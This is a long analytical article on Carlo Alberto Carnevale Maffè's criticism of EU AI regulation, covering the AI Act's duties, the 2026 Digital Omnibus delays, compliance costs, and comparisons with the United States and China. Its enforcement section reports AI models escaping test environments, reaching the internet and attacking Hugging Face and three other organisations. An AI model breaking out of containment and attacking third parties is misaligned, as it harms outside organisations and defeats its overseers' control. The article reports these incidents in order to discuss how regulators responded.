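# Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè on EU regulation of AI and the AI Act

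## Who Carnevale Maffè is and what the AI Act requires

Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè is an Italian academic who teaches strategy at SDA Bocconi, the business school of Bocconi University in Milan, and comments on the economy in Italian newspapers and on radio and television. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI and applies to both European companies and foreign companies that sell in the EU.

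Critics of the AI Act argue that Europe wrote binding rules for AI before it had a strong AI industry, and that the rules now hold that industry back. Carnevale Maffè has written on European technology policy during this dispute. To weigh his views, readers need to know his position in the technology business and what the Act requires of companies.

### Career and business roles

Carnevale Maffè is Associate Professor of Practice of Strategy and Entrepreneurship at SDA Bocconi, according to the school's profile, *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè*. He has a degree in political science from the University of Milan and a master's in international economics and management from SDA Bocconi. He researches innovation strategy, new business models and competitive intelligence, and has written teaching cases on companies including Google and Facebook. The school's faculty page, *Carlo Alberto Carnevale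 Maffe'*, lists artificial intelligence among his teaching subjects. He therefore approaches AI regulation from business strategy rather than law or computer science.

He is also a journalist by profession, with membership of the Italian association of professional journalists. He writes economic commentary for the news programmes of Mediaset, the commercial broadcaster, and has run programmes on Radio 24, the station of the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. An older biography, UPA's *CarloAlberto Carnevale-Maffé*, adds a programme of economic analysis on Radio Capital and interviews with the foreign financial press. (UPA is the association of Italian advertisers.)

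Carnevale Maffè served on an e-business steering committee for the European Commission's enterprise department and advised EUSALP, an EU project for the Alpine region. During the COVID-19 pandemic he was on the Italian government's data task force, which worked with the Commission's eHealth Network, according to the speaker profile *Prof. Carlo Alberto Carnevale-Maffé*.

His business posts are more numerous. In a 2026 biography, UPA describes him as an independent director of companies in "Technology & Artificial Intelligence", some of them publicly listed. He sits on the boards of the Italian IT companies Kirey Group and Deda Group, and of venture capital funds. He chairs ASM Energia, part of the A2A utility group, and advises multinationals on strategy. UPA's *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè* (2023) put his directorships under "Technology & Finance" and mentioned the venture capital fund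 United Ventures.

In 2018 he published *G Factor*, a book about Italian firms that grew with the help of Google's tools. According to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Hands, Head, Heart, Web*, his co-authors were Giampaolo Colletti and Diego Ciulli, and all profits went to the foundation, a digital-education charity. Ciulli was policy manager of Google Italia by May 2019, when the Florence chamber of commerce announced him as a speaker (*Un giorno con Google*, 2019), but it is unclear what post he held while writing the book.

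*The Contribution of the Digital B2C Marketplaces of the Alibaba Group* (Altomonte, Carnevale Maffè and colleagues, 2023) states on its title page that Alibaba commissioned the research. Alibaba also supplied the sales data, which the five authors combined with official statistics. They estimated that companies in the 27 EU countries sold €32.3 billion of goods to Chinese consumers through the group's platforms in 2022. For the four largest EU economies and the United Kingdom, they estimated that every €100 of sales contributed €87 to GDP. The method adds up the output of the sellers and their suppliers, and the spending of the workers in both. This gives a gross figure, because it does not subtract what the same firms would have sold through other channels. *East Driving Innovation*, a Bocconi University interview about Alibaba, also names Carnevale Maffè as the coordinator of an SDA Bocconi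 study of the company's first ten years in Italy.

None of this shows why he holds any opinion about AI law. It is also unclear whether any interest he may have would incline him for or against the AI Act. An information-technology company may lose from the Act because it must document what it builds, but it may also gain by selling customers help with compliance.

### How the AI Act works

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, added one during the negotiations. They adopted the law in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year.

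Most of the AI Act's duties fall on either the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank uses it to hire, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider has the heavier duties, but they pass to the bank if it sells the program under its own name, modifies it substantially, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose.

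The Act bans a short list of uses outright. Among them are:

- manipulation that causes significant harm
- social scoring
- building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet
- emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow exceptions.

High-risk systems are legal but carry the Act's heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam grading, border control and some police work. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and the product needs an outside conformity check. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task, but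 the provider must write down its assessment and register the system.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also design the system to be suitably accurate and secure, and so that a person can oversee it. The system must then undergo a conformity assessment, which the provider may carry out itself for most Annex III uses. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

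Transparency duties cover many systems that are not high-risk. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Some requirements are relaxed for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

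The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned use, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models. The higher figure applies to large companies, while the general rules apply the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €60,000 for a breach with the 3% limit under those rules.

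### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify much of EU digital law. The part on AI, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), became law in under eight months as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply.

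Its main effect is to delay the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
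| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (hiring, credit scoring and others) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
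| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The legislators explained the delay in the preamble, where they conceded that the result so far was "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" and blamed late technical standards and late national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself, probably with lawyers, what "appropriate" accuracy means. Critics of the AI Act can fairly cite the preamble as an official admission about compliance costs, but the admission is about how the EU carried out the law, and the legislators said in the same passage that they did not want to lower the level of protection.

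The delay is also longer in practice than the table shows. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are meant for public authorities. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. The Turin software house could therefore sell its hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years.

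Other amendments reduce the duties themselves. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Employers must take measures to support their staff's AI knowledge, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Regulation of AI in machinery moves largely from the AI Act to the machinery law, which the Commission must amend to give consistent protection.

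The Omnibus loosened some rules but also added two bans. These cover systems intended to make the prohibited material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. In January 2026, before the bans existed, the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X over sexualised images from its Grok tool under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

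### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most other AI. The European Union used the Omnibus to extend the Office's remit to many systems that run on a model from the same corporate group, so a chatbot and the model behind it will usually have the same supervisor. The national authority would normally still supervise the bank's hiring program.

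Providers of general-purpose models had been bound by their duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to punish breaches on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini in its WSGR Data Advisor. When documents are not enough, the Office can also test a model itself and may ask for access to the source code to do so, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A provider that refuses such a request can be fined.

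The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" between the Office and providers as its first tool of choice, and said it expected to continue or intensify them after August.

The first known test of the new powers concerns two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, although formal proceedings had not opened. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that they could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information"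 and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could apply in another way, with the escapes counting as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and attacks a third party's servers fits that definition poorly.

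## The argument that Europe regulates before it innovates

Carnevale Maffè has criticised the AI Act in print, though only in passing. In *I social network, l'antidoto non la malattia* (2025), a defence of social media for the newspaper *Il Foglio*, he wrote that Europe had fragmented its digital single market before that market existed. He blamed convoluted advance regulation and an obsession with risks instead of an interest in opportunities, and added in a parenthesis that Europe was carrying on undeterred with the AI Act.

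He wrote nothing more about the Act there, and did not name a provision, give a cost or identify a company that the Act had harmed. Readers have to infer his objection from his comments on older laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which has applied since 2018.

Carnevale Maffè's main complaint about the GDPR concerns scale. As a platform grows, it becomes more useful to each user and costs less per user to run. He argued that Europe denied its companies both advantages because its markets were too fragmented and because it practised what he called a paternalistic legal prohibitionism over data, which peaked with the GDPR and its many national supervisors. He also argued that excessive rules such as the GDPR had raised barriers to entry and so protected American incumbents from European start-ups.

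He also wrote that Europe "punishes what it has not been able to create" and saw envy as a motive for its fines on American platforms. Some regulators may be envious, but that has no bearing on whether a given rule does more harm than good.

The article's last section is headed "innovation before the rule", the closest he came to a slogan for the position. But he accepted there that manipulation, algorithmic dependence and loss of privacy are real risks. He wanted transparent algorithms, digital education and more competition, and he expected markets to do much of the policing. Advertisers, for instance, do not want their brands next to toxic posts, so a platform that tolerates such posts loses money. He did not say whether the law should require the transparency he wanted.

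### What he wants governments to do

Carnevale Maffè is not against state intervention in technology. In *PNRR*, the slides for a March 2022 talk, he criticised Italy's EU-financed post-pandemic recovery plan for spending on the wrong things (Carnevale Maffè, 2022). The money was supposed to change what European industry could supply, but he argued that Italy was using too much of it to buy existing computers and software packages for local government, with uncertain effects on productivity and more dependence on imported technology.

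He again argued from scale. The early stages of the digital supply chain, from processors to AI algorithms, have global economies of scale, while cloud installations work mostly at regional scale, and network connections and end-user applications at local scale. So he wanted governments to co-finance the early stages with private investors over the long term, and then commit to buying the results. His example was Gaia-X, a project for a federated European data infrastructure, which he presented as Europe's answer to Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco.

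In the 2022 slides, he explains at some length how badly directed public money made Europe dependent on foreign technology, and he doesn't mention regulation. This doesn't contradict his 2025 article, since Europe can both spend and regulate badly, but it makes it harder to conclude that he sees regulation as the whole problem.

A 2023 article in the magazine *Formiche* was about "fair share", the proposal that large online platforms should help pay for telecoms networks. Its title asks whether Brussels was attempting protectionism. According to Formiche's summary, Carnevale Maffè proposed overcoming the fragmentation of Europe's telecoms operators, awarding radio spectrum on the merits of applicants' plans, and ending the exorbitant licence fees that had crippled operators' finances for years. Here too he blamed fragmentation, along with the fees that governments charge.

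### The argument in two premises

Carnevale Maffè has not set out the regulation-first argument step by step. The following is a reconstruction of the argument as critics of the AI Act commonly use it:

1. The EU adopted binding rules on AI before it had a strong AI industry.
2. Those rules raise costs and uncertainty for European companies by enough to hold the industry back.

His remark about a market fragmented before it existed fits the first premise. His claim about barriers to entry fits the second, but he made it about the GDPR. All he said about the AI Act is that it continues the same habit. Anyone arguing that the Act is damaging European companies would need evidence from another source.

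Giuliano Noci, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, described two AI bubbles in *Se l'innovazione in Europa soffoca tra i regolamenti* (2025), an article for *Il Sole 24 Ore*: a financial one in the United States and a "regulation bubble" in Europe. He blamed the European one for preventing the birth of big technology companies and warned that it could now suffocate applications of AI as well. Carnevale Maffè's article contains no such direct prediction about AI, which in Noci's case concerns the companies that apply it more than those that build the largest models.

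### Did the rules come first?

The first premise is mostly right about the chronology. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators adopted it while the leading models were American.

But although the Act has been adopted, its duties for hiring software and other Annex III systems start only in December 2027, so the cost of complying with them cannot have made any company fall behind by 2025. The Act could still have done harm earlier if investors expected the duties and avoided European companies, or if founders moved abroad. That is plausible, but an effect of expectations needs its own evidence.

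The GDPR example has a similar timing problem. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and both were giants long before the GDPR applied. Carnevale Maffè could answer that the GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had written into its own national law, so European data rules were already fragmented when Google was a start-up. This would also fit his description of the GDPR as a high point, which implies that something came before it. But it would take a good deal of evidence to show that a data protection directive is why Google did not start in Europe. In the article, he refers to scholars who warned about fragmentation decades ago, but does not name them.

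His fragmentation argument also gives some support to the AI Act, which is a regulation and so applies directly in all 27 member states. Without it, a software company could have faced separate AI laws in France, Spain and Germany. A critic who thinks fragmentation is Europe's great weakness has some reason to prefer a single European law, even a mediocre one, to 27 good national laws.

The argument is stronger when applied to the Act's enforcement. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems and may interpret the same text differently, as happened with the GDPR. Member states can also pass supplementary laws, as Italy did with Law 132 of 2025. If Carnevale Maffè mainly objects to the number of supervisors, the natural remedy is a stronger AI Office in Brussels. The Digital Omnibus has already gone some way in that direction.

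Another argument for regulating early is that the first big market to write rules may set them for everyone. Foreign companies that want European customers have to comply anyway, and may find it cheaper to build one product for the whole world. Carnevale Maffè seems unlikely to give this argument much weight. In a September 2026 article he argued, according to Formiche's summary, that there is no longer a single table where countries negotiate universal rules, only dozens of overlapping groups. He was writing about globalisation in general, so applying his point to AI law is an inference.

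### What rules have cost so far

The second premise is the important one, because regulating early is only a problem if the rules are expensive. The GDPR has been in force long enough to test that premise.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop the small ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

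This is close to what Carnevale Maffè alleged about American incumbents, but the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018. The effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. This evidence therefore supports his claim that the GDPR raised barriers, but not that it raised them "out of all proportion".

A second test came on 31 March 2023, when the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, announced an order against OpenAI. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and controls. The Garante acted under the GDPR, since the AI Act was still a draft.

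The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. Using data from GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, they compared the output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries before and after the announcement. If output in both groups would have followed the same trend without the block, any divergence after the announcement is the block's effect.

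Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, a strong figure for critics of regulation, but then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so many people had presumably regained access to ChatGPT.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, weakened support for that number. It used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found a mixed effect. During the ban, experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more and better code in the short run, possibly because they had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The models of early 2023 were also far weaker than today's, which can do a day's programming on their own,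 so a block now would probably reduce productivity much more. Either way, a sudden four-week ban on one product is weak evidence about the effects of a law that companies have had years to prepare for.

The block is better evidence for Carnevale Maffè's point about national supervisors. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, the GDPR's system of a single lead authority did not apply, and each country's authority could act alone. Italy's did, so programmers in Milan lost access to a tool that programmers in Paris could still use under the same European law.

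### A small company with a hiring program

Only forecasts exist for the AI Act itself. Suppose, for example, that a software company in Turin has a turnover of €2 million and sells a program that ranks CVs.

The exemption for systems without significant risk never covers those that profile people, and a program that scores applicants on their personal data almost certainly does. So the company has to set up a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products and for assigning responsibility inside the firm. It then does the risk, data and documentation work for the program itself. Next it checks for itself whether the program meets the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. After the first sale it has to keep monitoring how the program performs and report serious incidents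 to the authorities.

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it forecast that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking conformity could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total would be between 5% and 9% of the system's value, which is a burden a company can bear and probably less than it spends on sales.

Those figures leave out the largest item. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that worked on the supporting study for the Commission, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. For the Turin company, the set-up alone would take 10% to 17% of a year's turnover. A company that already has such a system, for example because it sells medical devices, would pay much less.

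Both sets of numbers are 2021 forecasts based on a draft that legislators later changed. The higher one probably overstates the burden on a very small firm, since the final Act lets companies scale the system to their size. Real figures won't be available until the duties apply.

Still, how the cost varies with sales matters as much as its size. A quality management system costs roughly the same whether a company sells ten copies or ten thousand, and a multinational can spread that cost over many products and barely notice it. Carnevale Maffè's claim about the GDPR and American incumbents rests on this mechanism, which also applies to the AI Act, although he did not make that connection himself. Critics add that when a company with €2 million in turnover spends money on lawyers, it has less left for research.

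Companies also face uncertainty. As long as the technical standards are missing, a cautious company will aim for more accuracy than the law may require. Carnevale Maffè made a similar argument about social media platforms, which he said will delete too much to avoid legal risk if the law makes them answerable for what users post. A software company might likewise drop a useful feature because it can't be sure the feature is legal. The EU has now delayed the duties until standards exist, which addresses much of the uncertainty but very little of the fixed cost.

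### The case that rules help small companies

Defenders of the Act reply that small companies are also customers. The Turin company probably rents its language model from a much larger provider and builds the program on top. If the model marks down women's CVs, the Turin company will get the complaints, but it can't inspect the training data or demand changes. Without the Act's documentation duty for model providers, a company with a dozen employees would have to negotiate with one of the richest companies in the world to learn what the model can and can't do.

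This argument mattered in November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments wanted to leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct. Italian signatories of an appeal that month called for binding rules, arguing that smaller firms would otherwise carry risks they could not control. This is a good argument for the chapter on those models, but a much weaker one for the high-risk duties, which fall on the Turin company itself.

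A broader claim is that compliance helps sell the product. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, a law professor at Milan's Bicocca university, both expected companies to discover that European rules are "an added value". A bank may prefer a hiring program with documentation that its lawyers can read. But the prediction depended on Europe first making its rules an enabler and not a brake. Supporters and critics both seem to think the GDPR went badly, and the newspaper also carried a call for companies to start adapting early so that the AI Act would not leave them stranded as the GDPR had.

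The deeper disagreement is over whether markets can do the job Carnevale Maffè gives them. His social media example works because the advertiser who suffers the embarrassment is also the paying customer. The bank pays for the hiring program, but the harm falls on the rejected applicant. She usually doesn't know that a program ranked her CV 212th, let alone why, and she can't take her business elsewhere because she was never a customer.

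A supporter of "innovation before the rule" could answer that discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and that courts can punish it afterwards without requiring paperwork in advance. This is the best version of the position because it keeps the protection while removing the fixed cost of that paperwork.

Wrongdoing can be hard to prove when the law relies on punishing companies afterwards. To win in court, the applicant needs to know how the program ranked people and on what data, and a company that never had to keep logs or documentation may have nothing to show her. Some of the paperwork required in advance therefore makes later punishment possible.

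Carnevale Maffè's most recent remarks on AI are closer to the Act than his article in *Il Foglio* suggests. Giornale di Brescia's *Cardinale Maffè* (2026), whose headline gets his name wrong, reports that he told a business audience in Brescia on 1 December 2026 that Italy needs "a new constitution of work". He said companies should stop paying people by the hour and instead pay them for handling exceptions that machines can't, for the judgement needed to validate an algorithm's answers, for their experience, and for taking responsibility with their signature. AI agents would do the routine work, while people would manage risk and answer for decisions.

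The newspaper does not report him mentioning the AI Act or saying whether his advice would need legislation, and he seems to have been talking about how companies organise and pay their staff. But the Act requires something similar, because the bank that uses the hiring program must assign a competent person to oversee it. The Commission forecast in 2021 that such oversight would cost a user of high-risk AI about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A bank that took Carnevale Maffè's advice would already be paying for much of this oversight.

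## The comparison with the United States and China, and European competitiveness

Carnevale Maffè has compared Europe with the United States and China in articles about trade and in slides about AI. The articles do not discuss AI law, but one set of slides contains his most detailed criticism of the AI Act.

In January 2025 he wrote about how Brussels was balancing its relations with the United States and China. According to Formiche's summary, he argued that growing American suspicion of China was making it harder for European companies to keep up trade and investment with Beijing. This claim is about market access and would hold whether or not Europe had an AI Act.

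He was calmer about trade as a whole in *Vi spiego la nuova mappa della globalizzazione* (2026). He argued that globalisation had not collapsed, citing an index that has tracked more than 200 countries since 1970. He said companies had learned from the pandemic and the Suez Canal blockage that relying on one supplying country is dangerous, and were buying from more countries. He treated American tariffs as the exception, because Washington uses them as a general political lever.

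He also described China as a technological competitor that exports systems, standards and capital, and no longer as the world's low-cost manufacturer. His point about suppliers also applies to AI, although he did not make the connection. A European company that rents its model from a single American supplier is exposed in the same way, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give it a second source.

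### His figures on AI

*A.I. & PRODUTTIVITA’* (2024), his slides for a talk in Rome that November, presents Europe as trailing the United States and China in AI. He put China's share of AI patents at over 61%, the United States' at 21% and all of Europe's at no more than 2%. He cited 109 foundation models, the large models on which others build products, from American developers and 7 from the EU. The United States had founded almost 5,000 AI start-ups and the EU fewer than 1,000. Europe had 22% of investment deals in AI start-ups, against 43% for the United States and 30% for China, and he complained that it was investing too little.

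These figures are now old, and some of them measure less than they seem to. One slide lists 5,381 data centres in the United States, 521 in Germany and 449 in China. This count ignores the size of the centres, so it is a poor measure of computing power, in which Germany is not ahead of China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15%.

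Osservatorio CPI, a public-finance research centre at Milan's Catholic University, found that AI companies in Europe received $24 of funding per inhabitant, far less than in the United States but more than the $12 in China. These per-head figures make Europe look stronger than it is, because training a leading model takes a great deal of money in one place.

Near the end of the 2024 slides, Carnevale Maffè invited his audience to try developing an AI application in Europe after the AI Act. He listed fourteen things a start-up would have to do before releasing a product for education. The slide gives no source for the list, and the wording may not be his own. Much of the list is right, including the risk management, documentation and logging, but three items are wrong for a European start-up. The start-up would check its own conformity without needing an outside certificate, the school would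 assess the effect on fundamental rights, and only providers based outside the EU need an authorised representative there.

A bigger problem is that the Act treats only some educational applications as high-risk, namely systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should receive or watch for cheating in exams. A program that explains fractions and leaves the marking to the teacher is exempt from almost the whole list. So the slide, with corrections, is a reasonable guide for a start-up that grades exams, but misleading for AI start-ups in general.

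Most of the evidence in the talk also points to causes other than the Act. Carnevale Maffè predicted that countries with the most expensive energy would fall behind in computing infrastructure, and called Europe's electricity grids the oldest in the world. UPA notes that he chairs an energy company, so he knows the sector and has an interest in it. None of the Act's duties applied yet when he spoke.

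His slides for a January 2026 talk in Rome, *Dual-Use Education*, do not mention the Act. They repeat his contrast between a "mid-tech" EU and a "high-tech" United States, and his prediction that generative AI will mostly benefit economies rich in data. He proposed a "fifth freedom" for infrastructure, data and talent, alongside the free movement of goods, services, capital and people, and a "28th regime" to put it into effect. That term usually means an optional set of European rules that a company can choose instead of a country's national law. He is therefore asking for more European law, as long as it spares companies from dealing with 27 national versions.

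### Rules in the United States and China

The common slogan among commentators that America innovates, China builds and Europe regulates is roughly right about Washington, but it leaves out the American states and is wrong about China. *Usa-Cina, guerra fredda dell'Ai*, a July 2026 opinion piece in Giornale di Brescia, gives an Italian variant in which Europe hesitates between Trump's closed model and Xi's open-source one.

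President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told federal agencies to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, and no federal law resembles the AI Act.

However, several states have passed binding laws. California requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, but then postponed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

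If the Turin company with the CV-ranking program tried to sell it in the United States, employers in New York City would need an independent bias audit before using it. The AI Act does not require such an audit in Milan. The company would also have to check the law in other states one by one. For hiring software, at least, Carnevale Maffè's complaint about fragmentation fits American law better than European law.

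China has had binding AI rules for longer than Europe. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deepfakes and other synthetic content in January 2023, and those on generative AI services for the public in August 2023. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A company that offers a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. It is also responsible for what the chatbot writes, including anything the Communist Party considers subversive.

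DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model triggered a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, has worked under binding AI rules since it released its first model in November 2023. DeepSeek and Alibaba are now among the leading developers of open-weight models, so a country can have both AI regulation and a strong AI industry.

But this does not show that the rules imposed no burden. China's largest internet companies were already huge when the rules arrived, and regulators softened the generative AI rules between the draft and the final text. Those rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. Cardillo, in *Cina e AI generativa*, attributes the industry's growth to public investment, local talent and infrastructure, which may have outweighed the burden. The Chinese rules also mainly control content, so they are a poor guide to the cost of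 a European quality management system.

Europe could also learn from DeepSeek. *Meno chip, più cervello. La lezione di DeepSeek all'Europa* (2026), an article in Formiche, contrasted DeepSeek's approach with that of American companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on ever larger models and depend on scarce memory chips. Europe cannot match that spending, so it has more reason than the United States to look for efficient methods.

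### Building AI and using it

These comparisons are mainly about who builds AI, but most European companies will only use it. Calvano (2026), in *IA e competitività*, argued that Europe's problem is adoption, not invention. AI saves measurable time on individual tasks, but whether that leads to growth depends on how much of the economy those tasks make up, whether adoption is profitable, and whether companies also invest in data, software, skills and organisation. The EU seems to want both invention and adoption. Conte (2026), in *Industrial AI, viene prima lo sviluppo o l'adozione?*, reported on a new EU plan for industrial AI meant to strengthen competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

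Europe's position looks very different on the two measures. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives figures for investment and models in 2024, the last year before any of the AI Act's duties applied. It also cites a McKinsey survey on how many organisations use AI. The European Investment Bank surveyed companies in the EU and the United States about generative AI in 2025.

| Measure | Europe | United States | China |
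|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 (AI Index) | Under $4.6 billion in every country | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Notable new models, 2024 (AI Index) | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Organisations using AI, 2024 (McKinsey) | 80% | 82%, North America | 75%, Greater China |
| Companies using generative AI, 2025 (European Investment Bank) | 37%, EU only | 36% | not covered |

Europe is far behind in building AI and about level in using it, at least by the crude measure of whether companies use it at all. A company where two employees draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its factory around AI, so these surveys could easily hide a large American lead in how intensively companies use it. McKinsey's respondents also tend to work for larger organisations. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys companies with at least ten employees and found that only 20%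 used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

The Eurostat figures also vary widely within the EU. In 2025 the share was 42% in Denmark, about 16% in Italy and 5% in Romania. All three countries have the same AI Act and GDPR, so the text of European law cannot explain the eightfold difference between Denmark and Romania. National enforcement might explain a little of it, but the size of companies, their skills and the kind of work they do probably explain much more.

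In 2025, Istat, the Italian statistical office, asked companies that had considered using AI but decided against it to give their reasons. Nearly 60% named a lack of skills, and nearly half named unclear legal consequences. This is some of the better evidence for critics of European regulation, but the survey doesn't show which law worried the companies, and managers can easily blame a law even if it wasn't the real reason.

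### Draghi's barriers and Bradford's reply

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, has argued that Europe caused much of the gap itself. In a speech at the Politecnico di Milano, Draghi (2025) said that over twenty years Europe had gone from welcoming new technologies to raising barriers to innovation and its adoption. In the first phase of the digital revolution, its productivity growth fell to about half the American rate. He expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, so hesitant countries would fall behind quickly.

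He had been more specific that September, when he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. He also said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, gives an estimate of that size. They used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare similar European and American companies before and after the GDPR. The European companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American ones.

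If Carnevale Maffè is right that AI favours economies rich in data, this study is the best evidence that regulation has hurt Europe's prospects. Some of the deleted data may have been useless, or data that companies should never have kept, and the study does not measure privacy gains. Still, the effect is large, and it extends to ordinary companies that use technology as well as those that build it.

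Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, had already made the opposing case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argued that strict digital regulation is not the main reason Europe lacks technology giants. She blamed a fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and Europe's poor record in attracting foreign talent.

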